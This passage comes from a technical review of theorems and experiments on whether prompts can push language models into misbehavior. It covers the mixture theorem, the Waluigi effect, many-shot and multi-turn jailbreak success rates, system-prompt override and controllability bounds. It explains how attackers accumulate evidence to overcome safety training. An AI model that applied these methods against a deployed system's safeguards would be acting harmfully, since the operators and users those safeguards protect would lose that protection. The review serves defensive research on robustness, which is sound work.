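If a model disregards all but the last three sentences of a prompt, and each of those can add at most 5 to the log-odds, then no prompt can raise the log-odds from −24 to above −9. The chance that P₋ writes the reply stays below one in 8,000. The model might instead disregard text from a low-ranked source when that text conflicts with its instructions. Wallace and colleagues aimed for something close to this when they trained a model to answer as if it had never seen misaligned instructions. However, the per-sentence cap must hold for the most persuasive sentences an attacker can find, and β describes only the average.

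Suppose that after each sentence the bad writer hands over to the good one with probability 0.3, and that the good writer almost never hands back. Even if the prompt makes it certain that the bad writer wrote its last sentence, the next sentence is bad with probability at most 0.7. The theorem's conclusion fails for this model, but an attacker who can succeed 70 percent of the time still needs only a couple of attempts. If the bad writer hands over with probability 0.999, the maximum drops to about 0.001. Switching therefore gives real protection only if the model returns to the good writer quickly.

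Wolf and colleagues discuss several limitations of their result. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, so a model could write one bad sentence and then recover. They suggest scoring paragraphs instead, which would change the values of α and β. Nobody has access to the true P₋ of a deployed model, so an attacker would need a substitute for it to construct a prompt the way the proof does. The prompt lengths are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may exist. They also assume that every sentence has a true score, but people disagree about what counts as bad, and their judgments can depend on how much text they read at once.

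### Two measurements on Llama 2

To estimate β, Wolf and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 13B chat, which had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). No known method extracts a mixture component from a model, so they used stand-ins. P₋ was a copy of the chat model fine-tuned on statements showing a bad attitude, and P₊ was the unmodified chat model. They used P₋ to generate prompts of increasing length, sampled 64 eight-token continuations from P₋ after each prompt, and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to those continuations. For agreeableness, the estimated divergence stayed at 20 or above as the prompts grew. For hostility to immigrants, it was a little over half as large.

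In a second experiment, they trained another P₋ on statements in a different format and gave its text to the chat model, which they now treated as the whole mixture. This time the divergence between the two models shrank as the prompt grew. A line through the values for the first three sentences gave a ratio (log 1/α)/β of about 3 sentences. They also sampled 32 replies from the chat model after each sentence of ten prompts and classified them by hand. The replies turned from good to bad at roughly 3 sentences.

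A simple inequality tests whether a stand-in could be a real component. If the whole model P contains P₋ with weight α, then P gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it. The divergences of P₋ from P, summed over sentences, therefore cannot exceed log 1/α. Wolf and colleagues suggest values between 18 and 30 for log 1/α. In the first experiment, two sentences at 20 each add up to 40, so that P₋ cannot be a component of the chat model with any weight in their range.

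Wolf and colleagues chose the format of the first P₋ because the chat model resisted the text and could therefore serve as the good component. The second P₋ did change the model's behavior. Whether the same model resisted thus depended on how the bad text was formatted, which a theory about bad behavior in general does not predict. The fitted line isn't quite consistent either. A straight line that starts at log 1/α and reaches zero after three sentences passes through two thirds and one third of its starting height, so the values add up to twice the permitted total. Wolf and colleagues call the values they extracted approximations.

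Still, a chat model went from good replies to bad ones within a few sentences, at roughly the point the fitted curve predicted. This is decent evidence that some models respond to some kinds of bad text much as a mixture would. It comes from one family of models, released in 2023, and covers a couple of attitudes that are far easier to elicit than a behavior like leaking a PIN.

### Rarer but easier to single out

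Wolf and colleagues repeated the second experiment with the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which has had no RLHF. The fitted β was between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the value from the same kind of fit on the chat model (not the figure of 20, which came from the other experiment). They conjecture that RLHF lowers α, making bad behavior rarer, but raises β, making it easier for a prompt to single out.

A hypothetical example shows how RLHF could backfire. For a pretrained model with α = 1/100 and β = 1.5, the theorem guarantees a misaligning prompt of about 7 sentences at ε = 0.01. If RLHF lowers α to 1 in 26 billion and raises β to 7.5, the guaranteed prompt shortens to 4 sentences, even though the model misbehaves far less often without an adversarial prompt.

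The measurements are consistent with the conjecture but don't establish it. After a single sentence, the pretrained model gave some bad replies and the chat model gave none, but the chat model then changed more abruptly. A small α with a large β would produce this pattern. But the two models received text in different formats, and format had already determined whether the chat model gave way. The fitted β also depends on the stand-ins, which were separately fine-tuned models. Wolf and colleagues leave the conjecture open, and settling it would take more than two behaviors on one pair of models.

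### Whether the evidence keeps adding up

Distinguishability requires every new sentence to add at least β of evidence. Wolf and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the evidence from the nth sentence shrinks like β/n^η, as long as η is below 1, because the total still grows without limit. With β = 5 and η = 1/2, reaching a total of 30 takes about 14 sentences, compared with 6 if the evidence stays constant. If the evidence shrinks faster, the guarantee can vanish. At η = 2, the total never exceeds about 8.2, so a model that starts at log-odds of −24 stays below −15 however long the prompt is.

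Experiments on newer models fit the slower kind of growth. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist, answering yes-or-no questions. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as that persona would. The log-odds of that answer closely followed b + cN^(1−η), where N is the number of examples and b is the starting value. With an extra term for direct changes to the model's internal activations, the formula's predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior.

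That is the same shape as the relaxed condition, and it changes how much protection rarity provides. If the exponent 1 − η is 1/2, an attacker who has to overcome twice the starting log-odds needs four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many under Theorem 1. But Bigelow and colleagues deliberately chose behaviors that they expected to reach nearly 100 percent within 128 examples, so their curves show how a behavior takes over, but not whether some behaviors in some models would level off before that.

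Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, extend the mixture to models that also accept images. Their harmful mode needn't always be harmful. If it produces a harmful reply with probability p_h, and the safe mode does so with probability p_s, then the chance of a harmful reply is

p_s + (p_h − p_s) × (probability of the harmful mode).

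With p_h = 0.6, no amount of evidence pushes the chance above 0.6. They also subtract a discount for every pair of examples that repeat each other. This second change can undo the theorem's conclusion. Suppose each example adds 2 to the log-odds and each pair costs 0.1. The total peaks at 21 after about 20 examples, which is not enough to overcome a starting value of −24. (After the peak it falls, so a constant discount per pair can't be right for long prompts.)

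To test for two modes, Zhang and colleagues collected internal activations from Qwen3-VL-8B while it responded to prompts with different sets of examples, then fitted between one and four clusters. Two clusters scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra complexity, with 96,813 against 100,323 for three (lower is better). Wolf and colleagues had earlier found that a simple classifier could use Llama's activations to distinguish statements of good and bad behavior, with an average accuracy of about 95 percent over 100 behaviors. Both findings suggest that these models represent the difference between good and bad text. But the two clusters may reflect only the two kinds of example the experimenters used, and a cluster of activations is not a distribution over whole texts, let alone one that stays bad after every prompt.

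### The Waluigi effect

Wolf and colleagues also cite an informal version of the two-writer idea, Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023). It describes a pattern several people had noticed, that after a model is trained to have a desirable property, the exact opposite of that property becomes easier to bring out. The name comes from Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's Mario games, and his villainous counterpart Waluigi.

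Nardo treats a chatbot as a blend of characters in which the prompt updates each character's weight in a roughly Bayesian way. One character, the luigi, is sincerely polite, and another, the waluigi, only pretends to be. Either could write a polite line, but the luigi would never write a rude one, so a single rude line can remove the luigi from the blend. In the theorem's terms, the luigi is P₊, the waluigi is P₋, and a rude line is a sentence s with a very large ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s). Theorem 1 concerns how many such lines it takes to remove the luigi.

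The theorem does not cover a waluigi that pretends well, because its expected score after polite prompts is good, which violates the condition that P₋ be bad after every prompt. Nardo also conjectured that conversations drift toward the waluigi even when the user does not push them that way, because the change can happen at any line and is never reversed. An exact Bayesian mixture does not do this. Suppose the waluigi has a starting weight of 1 percent and is rude in one sentence out of ten. Fifty polite sentences reduce its weight to about one in 19,000. If the model keeps writing by itself, the chance that it is ever rude is 1 percent, the same as the starting weight. In Theorem 1, even a tiny α can be overcome because the user supplies the rude lines. A limited context window complicates this, because the model loses the evidence from old polite lines, but it also loses the evidence from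 old rude ones.

The theorem also does not explain why training for politeness should strengthen its opposite, since α and β are fixed before the prompt arrives. Wolf and colleagues come closest to an explanation with their conjecture that RLHF raises β. Nardo suggests that rules usually appear in text alongside people breaking them, and that once training has specified a character in detail, specifying its opposite takes only a little more information. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a different formal model of the effect, in which the trained model is a combination of subagents and a constraint on the whole changes the subagents.

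## What the mixture theorem implies for system prompts

Theorem 1 assumes that nothing precedes the attacker's text, but most deployed models receive a system prompt first. Theorem 2 of *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* covers this case. Under this theorem, a protective system prompt increases how long the attacker's text must be before the proof can guarantee misbehavior, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length, but it does not remove the guarantee.

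### The cost of overcoming a protective prompt

Write |s₀| for the number of sentences in the system prompt. The guaranteed length of the attacker's prompt becomes

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1.

The first term is the length from Theorem 1. The others come from treating the system prompt as evidence for the well-behaved component P₊. The theorem assumes that P₊ generated the system prompt and that each of its sentences moves the log-odds toward P₊ by less than β′ on average. Some system prompts will move the log-odds more than average, so the square-root term adds a margin based on the variance limit σ². With that margin, the guarantee covers all but a fraction δ of the system prompts that P₊ might generate. The final 1 counts a bad sentence that the attacker opens with, because this theorem assumes that the two components are easy to tell apart only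 once some bad behavior has appeared.

Wolf and colleagues estimated β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50 for agreeableness in Llama 2 13B chat, which makes σ/β about 0.35. Take δ = 0.1, log 1/α = 24 and ε = 0.01. Against a 10-sentence system prompt, the four terms are 1.5, 15, 3.5 and 1, for a total of 21 sentences. Against 20 sentences they are 1.5, 30, 4.9 and 1, or about 37. Without a system prompt, Theorem 1 gives 1.5. (The printed theorem has log 1/δ where its proof uses log 1/ε, but here that changes the result by only a tenth of a sentence.)

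The log-odds of the bad component P₋ start at −24, and the 10-sentence system prompt can lower them by 371, to −395. Each of the attacker's sentences then raises them by 20, so the attacker needs about 20 sentences to bring them above zero by a sufficient margin.

Like the length in Theorem 1, the figure of 21 sentences is an upper bound, so an attacker may need fewer. The theorem's conditions do not rule out a 20-token sentence in which each token is about 500 million times more likely under P₋ than under P₊. Each token would add 20 to the log-odds, so the sentence alone would add 400 and cancel the whole system prompt.

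The numbers may also be unreliable, because Wolf and colleagues estimated β′ and σ from text sampled from P₋, while the theorem requires their values for text sampled from P₊. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the right values could be quite different.

The delay in their experiment was much smaller. With a default system prompt in front of the bad text, Llama 2 13B chat resisted for about one more sentence. Wolf and colleagues see this as similar to the theorem's prediction, and the direction does agree. But with the values above, even a one-sentence system prompt would add 3.6 sentences to the theorem's upper bound. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because an upper bound can be loose and still correct. It also doesn't test proportionality, since they compared one system prompt with none.

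A separate measurement supports the extra opening sentence. When Wolf and colleagues gave both stand-in models neutral text, the divergence between them fell, but it returned to about 20 after one bad sentence.

### When the model's own replies count as evidence

Theorem 3 extends the analysis from a single prompt to a conversation. If a user asks for a racist statement, an aligned model will probably decline, and its refusal becomes part of the text it reads before the next reply. In the mixture, the refusal is evidence for P₊, just like a sentence of the system prompt, so the attacker has to outweigh it as well.

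For n replies of a sentences each, the user's messages need a total length of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + n[(β′/β)a + (σ/β)√(na/δ) + 1].

With the same values, five one-sentence refusals raise the total from 1.5 sentences to about 26, or roughly five sentences per message. The n appears under the square root because the proof must allow for an unusually persuasive refusal at any of the n turns. The theorem also limits the length of each message, so a rule against long messages would stop this attacker only if its limit were lower.

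Refusals thus delay the attacker without protecting the model permanently. Compatible with this, *BLINDSPOT* (2026) found that some runs of tool-using agents on long tasks began safely and later ended in an unsafe action. The effect was small for the strongest models and much larger for weaker ones. This finding does not show that accumulating evidence was the cause, since a long task also gives an agent more chances to make an ordinary mistake.

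Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found that attacks spread over several turns succeeded more often than prompts containing many examples of an assistant misbehaving. On HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, the examples succeeded 10.2 percent of the time, and two conversational attacks succeeded 46.0 and 89.3 percent of the time. The theorem might suggest instead that conversation is an inefficient way to attack, because the model's replies add evidence against the attacker. A likely reason for the difference is that these replies need not all be refusals. A partly compliant reply is evidence for P₋, but Theorem 3 counts every reply against the attacker.

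### A system prompt without rank

For a system prompt s₀ followed by user text u, Bayes' rule gives the odds of P₋ as

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s₀)/P₊(s₀) × P₋(u | s₀)/P₊(u | s₀).

In the theorem, the system prompt is only earlier text, so a sentence such as "Never reveal the PIN" has no authority over what follows. It helps to the extent that it is more probable under P₊ than under P₋. Ten friendly sentences about the weather would protect the PIN equally well if they provided the same evidence for P₊ over P₋. A long list of forbidden behaviors could even do harm if, in texts that contain such lists, those behaviors tend to follow.

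Theorem 2 describes a model without instruction priority. The developer and the user both supply evidence, and whoever supplies more determines the reply. Unsurprisingly, the user can override the developer under these rules, but this doesn't show whether a model that ranks its sources would fail in the same way.

A mixture could take account of rank because role labels are part of the text. If a customer swears at a shop assistant in a transcript, a reader does not conclude that the assistant is rude. Similarly, P₋ and P₊ might differ only in how the assistant replies and give almost the same probability to anything inside a user message. The last factor in the formula would then stay close to 1 whatever the user wrote. Theorem 2 avoids this case by letting the attacker use any text that P₋ might write, including text outside a user message. If the application controls the labels, the attacker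 has a smaller set of texts to choose from, and the proof would need a new assumption about the texts that remain.

Current open models do not yet treat user text this way. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on conflicting system and user messages, such as one requesting an answer in English and the other in French. The models followed the system message only 4 to 18 percent of the time. Adding a sentence saying that the system's instruction must always be followed raised this to at most 32 percent. When both instructions came in the user message and one was backed by a higher authority, such as a chief executive against an intern, the models followed that one 31 to 61 percent of the time, so a claim of authority in the text had more effect than the system label.

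Zeng and colleagues largely reversed this without retraining. Their method finds the parts of the network where the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the first word of the reply. It then scales up the stored contribution of the system's text and scales down that of the user's text. With this change, the models followed the system message in 70 to 92 percent of cases. The information needed to follow the system message was evidently already in the network but had too little weight. However, the method needs the conflicting stretches of text as input, and a deployed model would have to identify them itself.

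The position of examples in a prompt also matters, although their order makes no difference in the simplest mixture, where examples are independent once the component is fixed. Chen and colleagues added a single example of a refused request to prompts full of harmful examples. Without it, the attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 63.5 percent of the time. Adding the refusal reduced this to 58.0 percent when it was placed at the start of the prompt, 42.5 percent in the middle and 4.2 percent at the end, after the final request. A system prompt normally sits at the start, where the refusal reduced the attack's success rate least.

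### If the user's influence had a ceiling

A toy model shows what rank could change, though it does not describe any trained system. Let the log-odds of P₋ start at −24 as before, but suppose that user text of any length can raise them by at most c in total. Suppose also that P₋ always breaks the rule and P₊ never does.

| Ceiling c | Highest log-odds of P₋ | Worst-case violation rate | Expected attempts per violation |
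|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 26 billion |
| 10 | −14 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 million |
| 20 | −4 | 0.018 | 56 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 30 | +6 | 0.998 | 1 |

With c = 10, the odds of P₋ stay below one in a million however long the prompt is, so worst-case robustness holds with a small ε. The model keeps Theorem 1's permanently bad component but drops the assumption that the attacker's sentences keep adding evidence.

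A system prompt also works differently in the toy model. If it lowers the log-odds by another 10, the user cannot offset that by writing more, and the worst-case violation rate permanently falls by a factor of about 22,000. A system prompt that allows the model to reveal the PIN might instead add 40, which raises the log-odds to +16, and the model then gives the PIN to anyone who asks. The toy model therefore meets the usefulness condition for the PIN.

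The ceiling cannot apply to every behavior. A user who asks for Spanish may need to raise the probability of a Spanish reply from one in a million to nearly one, which takes a shift of well over 14. A model with c = 10 for every behavior would be safe but not very useful. The ceiling has to apply only where the user's request conflicts with higher-ranked text, so the model must recognize a conflict before it can limit the user's influence, and an attacker can try to disguise the conflict.

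In most current models, a normalization step just before the output already limits how far apart two logits can be. But the step doesn't ensure that this limit is low enough to matter. Whether training can lower it is an empirical question.

### Whether training produces a ceiling

The most direct evidence comes from prompts that contain many examples of an assistant misbehaving, because researchers can lengthen them one example at a time. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-probability of a harmful reply fell as a power law in the number of examples, and that fine-tuning changed the power law's intercept but not its slope.

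Such a law has the form C·n^(−a) for n examples. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −a. If a is 1/2 and training triples C, the attacker needs nine times as many examples to make the reply as likely as before. This makes the attack harder, but a long enough context window can hold the extra examples. Only a slope of zero would stop additional examples from making the reply more likely.

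Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a formula derived from Bayes' rule. The formula has separate parameters for the initial weight of a behavior and for how efficiently the model learns it from examples. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the initial weight of unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples the estimated weight still rose to nearly 1. In the mixture's terms, training changed α but did not stop evidence from accumulating. They suggest that instruction tuning may have used too little computation, compared with pretraining, to do more. Across seven tuned models, the formula did not fit clearly better than a plain power law or a logistic curve, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

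Training aimed at this attack did change the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some showed many examples of misbehavior followed by a proper reply, and the rest were ordinary conversations and harmless exercises in learning from examples. The slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, effectively flat, for prompts full of insults, and was flat or slightly positive on two sets of harmful questions. The attack almost never worked with 48 examples, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before.

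On a third set of harmful questions, the slope stayed negative, at −0.011. Ackerman and Panickssery extended that line and estimated that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times the context window they give for the model. But Chen and colleagues ran the untuned version of the same model on as many as 256 examples, so the context window offers less protection than the estimate suggests. Fine-tuning can therefore change the slope, contrary to the 2024 finding, but a flat line up to 48 examples doesn't establish a limit on the attack's success with more examples.

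Newer models fail less often, but their failure rate still rises with the number of examples. Chen and colleagues found that the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rose to 10.7 and 12.1 percent at 256 examples. Against Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 22.0 percent at 32 examples to 39.5 percent at 256. (Their main table gives the same 39.5 percent for Qwen at 32 examples, so one of the labels is probably wrong.) The rate against Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 64 examples, which a simple accumulation of evidence does not explain. None of these models is recent as of late 2026.

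Failure rates alone are also a poor way to find a ceiling. Suppose a model's log-odds of a harmful reply are −24 + 2√n after n examples. After 48 examples they are about −10, so a tester who draws a thousand replies will probably see no failures. At 144 examples, half the replies are harmful. The tester could see the rise in the log-probabilities long before the failures begin, so the slopes that Ackerman and Panickssery measured are more informative than their count of successful attacks.

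There are two competing accounts of why the examples add up. Bigelow and colleagues treat them as evidence. Their fitted curve keeps rising, and its predictions of how many examples each behavior would need to take over had a 0.97 correlation with the results in Llama-3.1-8B. In the 70-billion-parameter version, a few examples were often enough, so greater capability did not by itself lower the ceiling. Chen and colleagues instead compare reading N harmful examples to fine-tuning on them. As the examples increased from 1 to 16, the model's internal representation of a fixed harmful request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to that of harmless ones. But their formula for this shift averages over the N examples, so it predicts about the same shift for sixteen similar examples as for one, unless something else grows with N. Neither account includes a point where the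 accumulation would stop.

A ceiling would also have to hold for every text a user could write, not just repeated examples. GPT-4o failed 10 percent of the time against repeated examples and 89 percent of the time against the conversational attacks, so testing only repeated examples could have suggested a fairly low ceiling.

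## Which outputs some prompt can reach

The mixture theorem requires a permanently bad component, which nobody knows how to find in a real model. Other results don't rely on components and instead describe which outputs some input can produce. Some show that an attacker can reach almost every output and others that an attacker can reach almost none, mainly because they define inputs and outputs differently.

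### Reachable sets and controllability

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, into a chosen state. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues applied its definitions to language models. Some text x₀ is fixed, and a controller may add a prompt of up to k tokens. An output y is reachable from x₀ if at least one such prompt makes the model produce y, and the reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) contains every reachable output. The model decodes greedily, so each prompt leads to exactly one output. The controller may not write y into the text for the model.

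A model is fully controllable if every text is reachable from every x₀. Nobody can test that, so Bhargava and colleagues defined controllability on a dataset of pairs (x₀, y). A model is k-ε controllable on the dataset if y lies outside Rᵏ(x₀) for at most a fraction ε of the pairs. For example, if prompts of up to 10 tokens can produce y for three out of four pairs, the model is 10-ε controllable for any ε of at least 0.25.

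For instruction priority, x₀ is the system prompt and the attacker writes the rest of the input. Under greedy decoding, the instruction ranking holds against all prompts of up to k tokens if Rᵏ(x₀), the set of outputs those prompts can produce, contains no violation. A fully controllable model could not have a secure ranking, because some prompt would produce a violation.

### Ten tokens in front of a Wikipedia passage

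Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They ran an automated search for a prompt of at most 10 tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token.

When the target was the token that came next in the article, the search succeeded more than 97 percent of the time on every model, across 5,000 passages. In a second test, the targets were the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest after each of 25 passages. The search reached at least 85 percent of these (89 percent for Falcon-7b). In a third test, the targets came evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely, and the search reached 46 percent of them on Falcon-7b. Among the targets it reached, a token's original rank had little relation to the length of prompt needed. Some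 of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer.

A low starting probability thus gave these models little protection against steering. The 46 percent is a lower bound, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt works.

Still, the experiment differs from an attack on a system prompt in several ways. Each target was a single token, whereas a forbidden reply usually requires a particular sequence of tokens. A token can also rank first with a low probability, as long as every other token is less likely. The prompt came before the fixed text, where a system prompt normally goes, whereas an attacker's text comes after the system prompt. The models were also early ones, without training to prioritize instructions by source.

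Experiments on whole replies have found less control. *GenCtrl* (2026) estimates which values of a property, such as formality, a user can reach from every starting conversation, and reports that current models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks. *Controllable AI* (2026) tried to change the formality of Gemma3-4B's text through turn-by-turn corrections, and after five turns it still certified most of the range as unreachable. That certificate comes from sampling and covers only the kinds of correction the test allowed. It is decent evidence that ordinary users cannot steer this model precisely, but it says little about an attacker, who may write something the sample would almost never contain.

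### What one attention layer cannot produce

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that no prompt can make an attention layer, one part of the network, produce certain outputs. Almost all current language models are transformers, which use attention to pass information between positions in the text. For each position, an attention layer gives every visible token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers) computed from those tokens.

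A prompt can shift this average only so far. Suppose the fixed text alone would give an output with a component of size r at right angles to the target. To hit the target exactly, the prompt's contribution has to cancel that component. The theorem states that no prompt of k tokens can do so if

r > kγ, with γ = e^α σ_v M_u / g.

Here M_u is the largest size of a prompt token's vector, and σ_v is the most that the layer can stretch a vector before averaging. e^α limits the raw weight of one prompt token, and g is the total raw weight of the fixed text. If r = 3 and γ = 0.5, prompts of up to five tokens cannot reach the target. The theorem doesn't rule out reaching it with six or more tokens, but it doesn't show that a six-token prompt can do so.

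The condition is hard to satisfy. If the vectors of the prompt and the fixed text have the same maximum size, the formula can exclude a target only when the prompt has fewer tokens than the fixed text, so it excludes nothing when an attacker writes more than the developer did. The theorem also covers only a single layer and exact vectors, whereas a full model has many layers and can produce the same token from many different final vectors.

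### More outputs than prompts

A simpler limit applies to every model with deterministic decoding. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, for example, there are seven prompts of at most two tokens: the empty one, a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. Each prompt yields only one output, so at least one of the eight possible three-token outputs is unreachable from these prompts, however the model was trained.

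Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that varying N prompt tokens from a vocabulary of V gives at most V^N outputs. The true number is smaller because different prompts can lead to the same output. When Petrov et al. gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt, they got 24,426 different completions.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of up to 10 tokens and about 5 × 10⁵¹ outputs of exactly 11 tokens. These prompts can therefore reach at most about one in 50,000 of those outputs.

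Sampling weakens this limit but does not remove it. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) observes that an output that greedy decoding cannot reach has a probability of at most 50 percent under sampling. If the output had a higher probability, each of its tokens would have a probability above 50 percent given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding would have produced it.

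If the threshold is lowered to one in a million, each prompt can reach at most a million outputs, since their probabilities add up to 1. This count no longer limits how many 11-token outputs prompts of up to 10 tokens can reach, but those prompts can still reach at most one in 2,500 of the 12-token outputs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. For any transformer and any fixed probability threshold, some sufficiently long outputs stay out of reach if prompts can be no longer than a certain fraction of the output's length.

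### Why counting does not protect a secret

This limit concerns exact strings, and a violation is rarely one exact string. Suppose "The PIN is 1234" takes five tokens. Then about 1.6 × 10²⁸ of the 11-token outputs begin with it. If the reachable outputs were a random one in 50,000 of all outputs, they would include some 3 × 10²³ of these leaks, and the attacker needs one. (Real reachable sets are not random. A model that always refuses has a single reachable output and no leaks, which the count also permits.)

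Nearly all 11-token strings are gibberish, too. If about 100 tokens make sense at each position, there are 10²² sensible outputs and roughly 10²⁵ times as many short prompts. A model could therefore satisfy the counting limit and still have a prompt for every meaningful sentence of that length. The PIN alone might be only two tokens long, and ten-token prompts far outnumber two-token outputs, so the limit doesn't rule out any of those outputs.

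Yu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed transformer and a sufficiently long answer, a much shorter prompt barely changes the answer's average log-probability per token, because the prompt's share of the model's attention shrinks as the answer grows. This limits the prompt's influence, but the probability of the whole answer can still change greatly. Suppose a prompt raises the probability of a reply's first token from one in a million to one half and leaves the probabilities of the other 999 tokens unchanged. The average log-probability changes by only 0.013, yet the whole reply becomes 500,000 times more likely. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short prompt that gets a long forbidden reply started, after which the model continues from its own text.

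### Surjective networks

A function is surjective if every possible output has an input that produces it. On the real numbers, doubling is surjective, but squaring is not, because no real number squares to −1. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) asked which building blocks of modern networks are surjective. They count a block as almost always surjective if the exceptions, among parameter settings and among outputs, have zero volume. Training would be extremely unlikely to land on an exceptional parameter setting by chance.

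| Building block | Almost always surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron (ReLU or GeLU) | No | For a whole range of weights, one output coordinate has a minimum |
| Softmax attention | No | For a whole range of weights, a bounded first output also bounds the second |
| Linear attention (Retention) | Yes | Without softmax weights, outputs can grow without limit |
| Perceptron or attention with Pre-LayerNorm | Yes | The block adds a bounded change to its own input |

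Most language models use blocks of the last kind. Such a block normalizes its input x, which keeps the result within a fixed size, applies a function f and adds the original x back:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

However training changes f, f(LN(x)) still has some maximum size M. In one dimension, suppose M is 3 and the target output is 10. At x = 7 the block outputs at most 10, and at x = 13 it outputs at least 10. The output varies continuously with x, so it is exactly 10 for some x from 7 to 13.

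In more dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous function from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. For a target y, Jiang and Haghtalab define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). F maps a large enough ball into itself, so some point x* satisfies x* = y − f(LN(x*)), which rearranges to g(x*) = y. A stack of surjective blocks is also surjective, since one can work back from the last block to the first.

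The final vector determines the token scores, so for a typical token, some input gives it the highest score. Jiang and Haghtalab add that scaling up the final vector makes the token as likely as one wants. This scaling argument fails for most current models because their final normalization cancels the scaling.

A test on GPT-2 used 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which the model could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. For all 45 texts, an optimizer found input vectors that made the network's last layer produce the target text. It needed about ten seconds per token.

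### From vectors to typed text

The inputs in these proofs are arbitrary vectors, and a person typing into a chat window cannot supply those. Each typed token becomes one of a fixed list of vectors. In the one-dimensional example, if the only permitted inputs were 0, 5 and 20, none of them would lie between 7 and 13 and the target of 10 would be out of reach. Jiang and Haghtalab accordingly write that their theorems do not directly apply to prompt-based attacks. (This doesn't make typed prompts safe, since an attacker only needs a final vector close enough to the right one for the desired token to win.)

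The GPT-2 experiment gave the attacker another advantage, because the optimizer chose a separate input vector for every word of the target and the model never had to continue from its own output. In ordinary generation, the attacker stops writing and the model's own tokens become the next inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that two steps of such generation are never surjective if the model's output vector is fed straight back in. The blocks can move a vector only a limited distance C, so the second output lies within C of the first, and any pair farther apart is unreachable. Real models convert the first output into a token before feeding it back in, so this theorem does not identify a pair of tokens that no prompt can produce.

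The same inequality applies to chat models, where the application ends the input with a marker for the assistant's turn. The vector in the last position is therefore fixed, and the first output vector must lie within C of it, even if an attacker could choose every vector in the user's message. The surjectivity proof does not apply in this setting, but this does not guarantee security, because C may be large enough to allow every token.

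Jiang and Haghtalab mention two further limits. The first is that an input may exist without anyone being able to find it. Yu and colleagues show that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. But worst-case hardness is weak evidence about a particular model, and the search on Wikitext usually succeeded. The second limit is that the attacker must know the target in advance, so this kind of control does not reveal an unknown PIN. This second limit matters less for robots, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would do harm. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, in one common type of controller, almost any sequence of actions can be induced by some sequence of observations.

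### Skills a prompt can call up

Making a model produce one particular output is different from making it carry out a new task on every input. Petrov and colleagues studied the second problem using prefix-tuning, which places freely chosen vectors before the text at every layer of a frozen model. Any text prompt placed first corresponds to some prefix, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to such prompts.

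Within one attention layer, a prefix takes a share a of the attention and leaves the rest in its old proportions. If a position gave weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two words and the prefix takes half, the weights become 0.3 and 0.2. The layer's output changes from t to

a·v + (1 − a)·t,

where v is a vector that depends only on the prefix. The prefix can push the output toward v, but it cannot make this layer prefer the second word to the first.

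Petrov and colleagues trained a small one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, with 91 percent accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85 percent accuracy, while the best prefix for that task gave 0 percent. They then trained another model on four tasks, including both sorting orders, with no indication of which task to perform. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90 percent accuracy. In a larger model, a prefix could combine two learned skills, sorting and adding one, with 93 percent accuracy. Accuracy was only 1 percent on a counting task that needed a skill the model had not learned.

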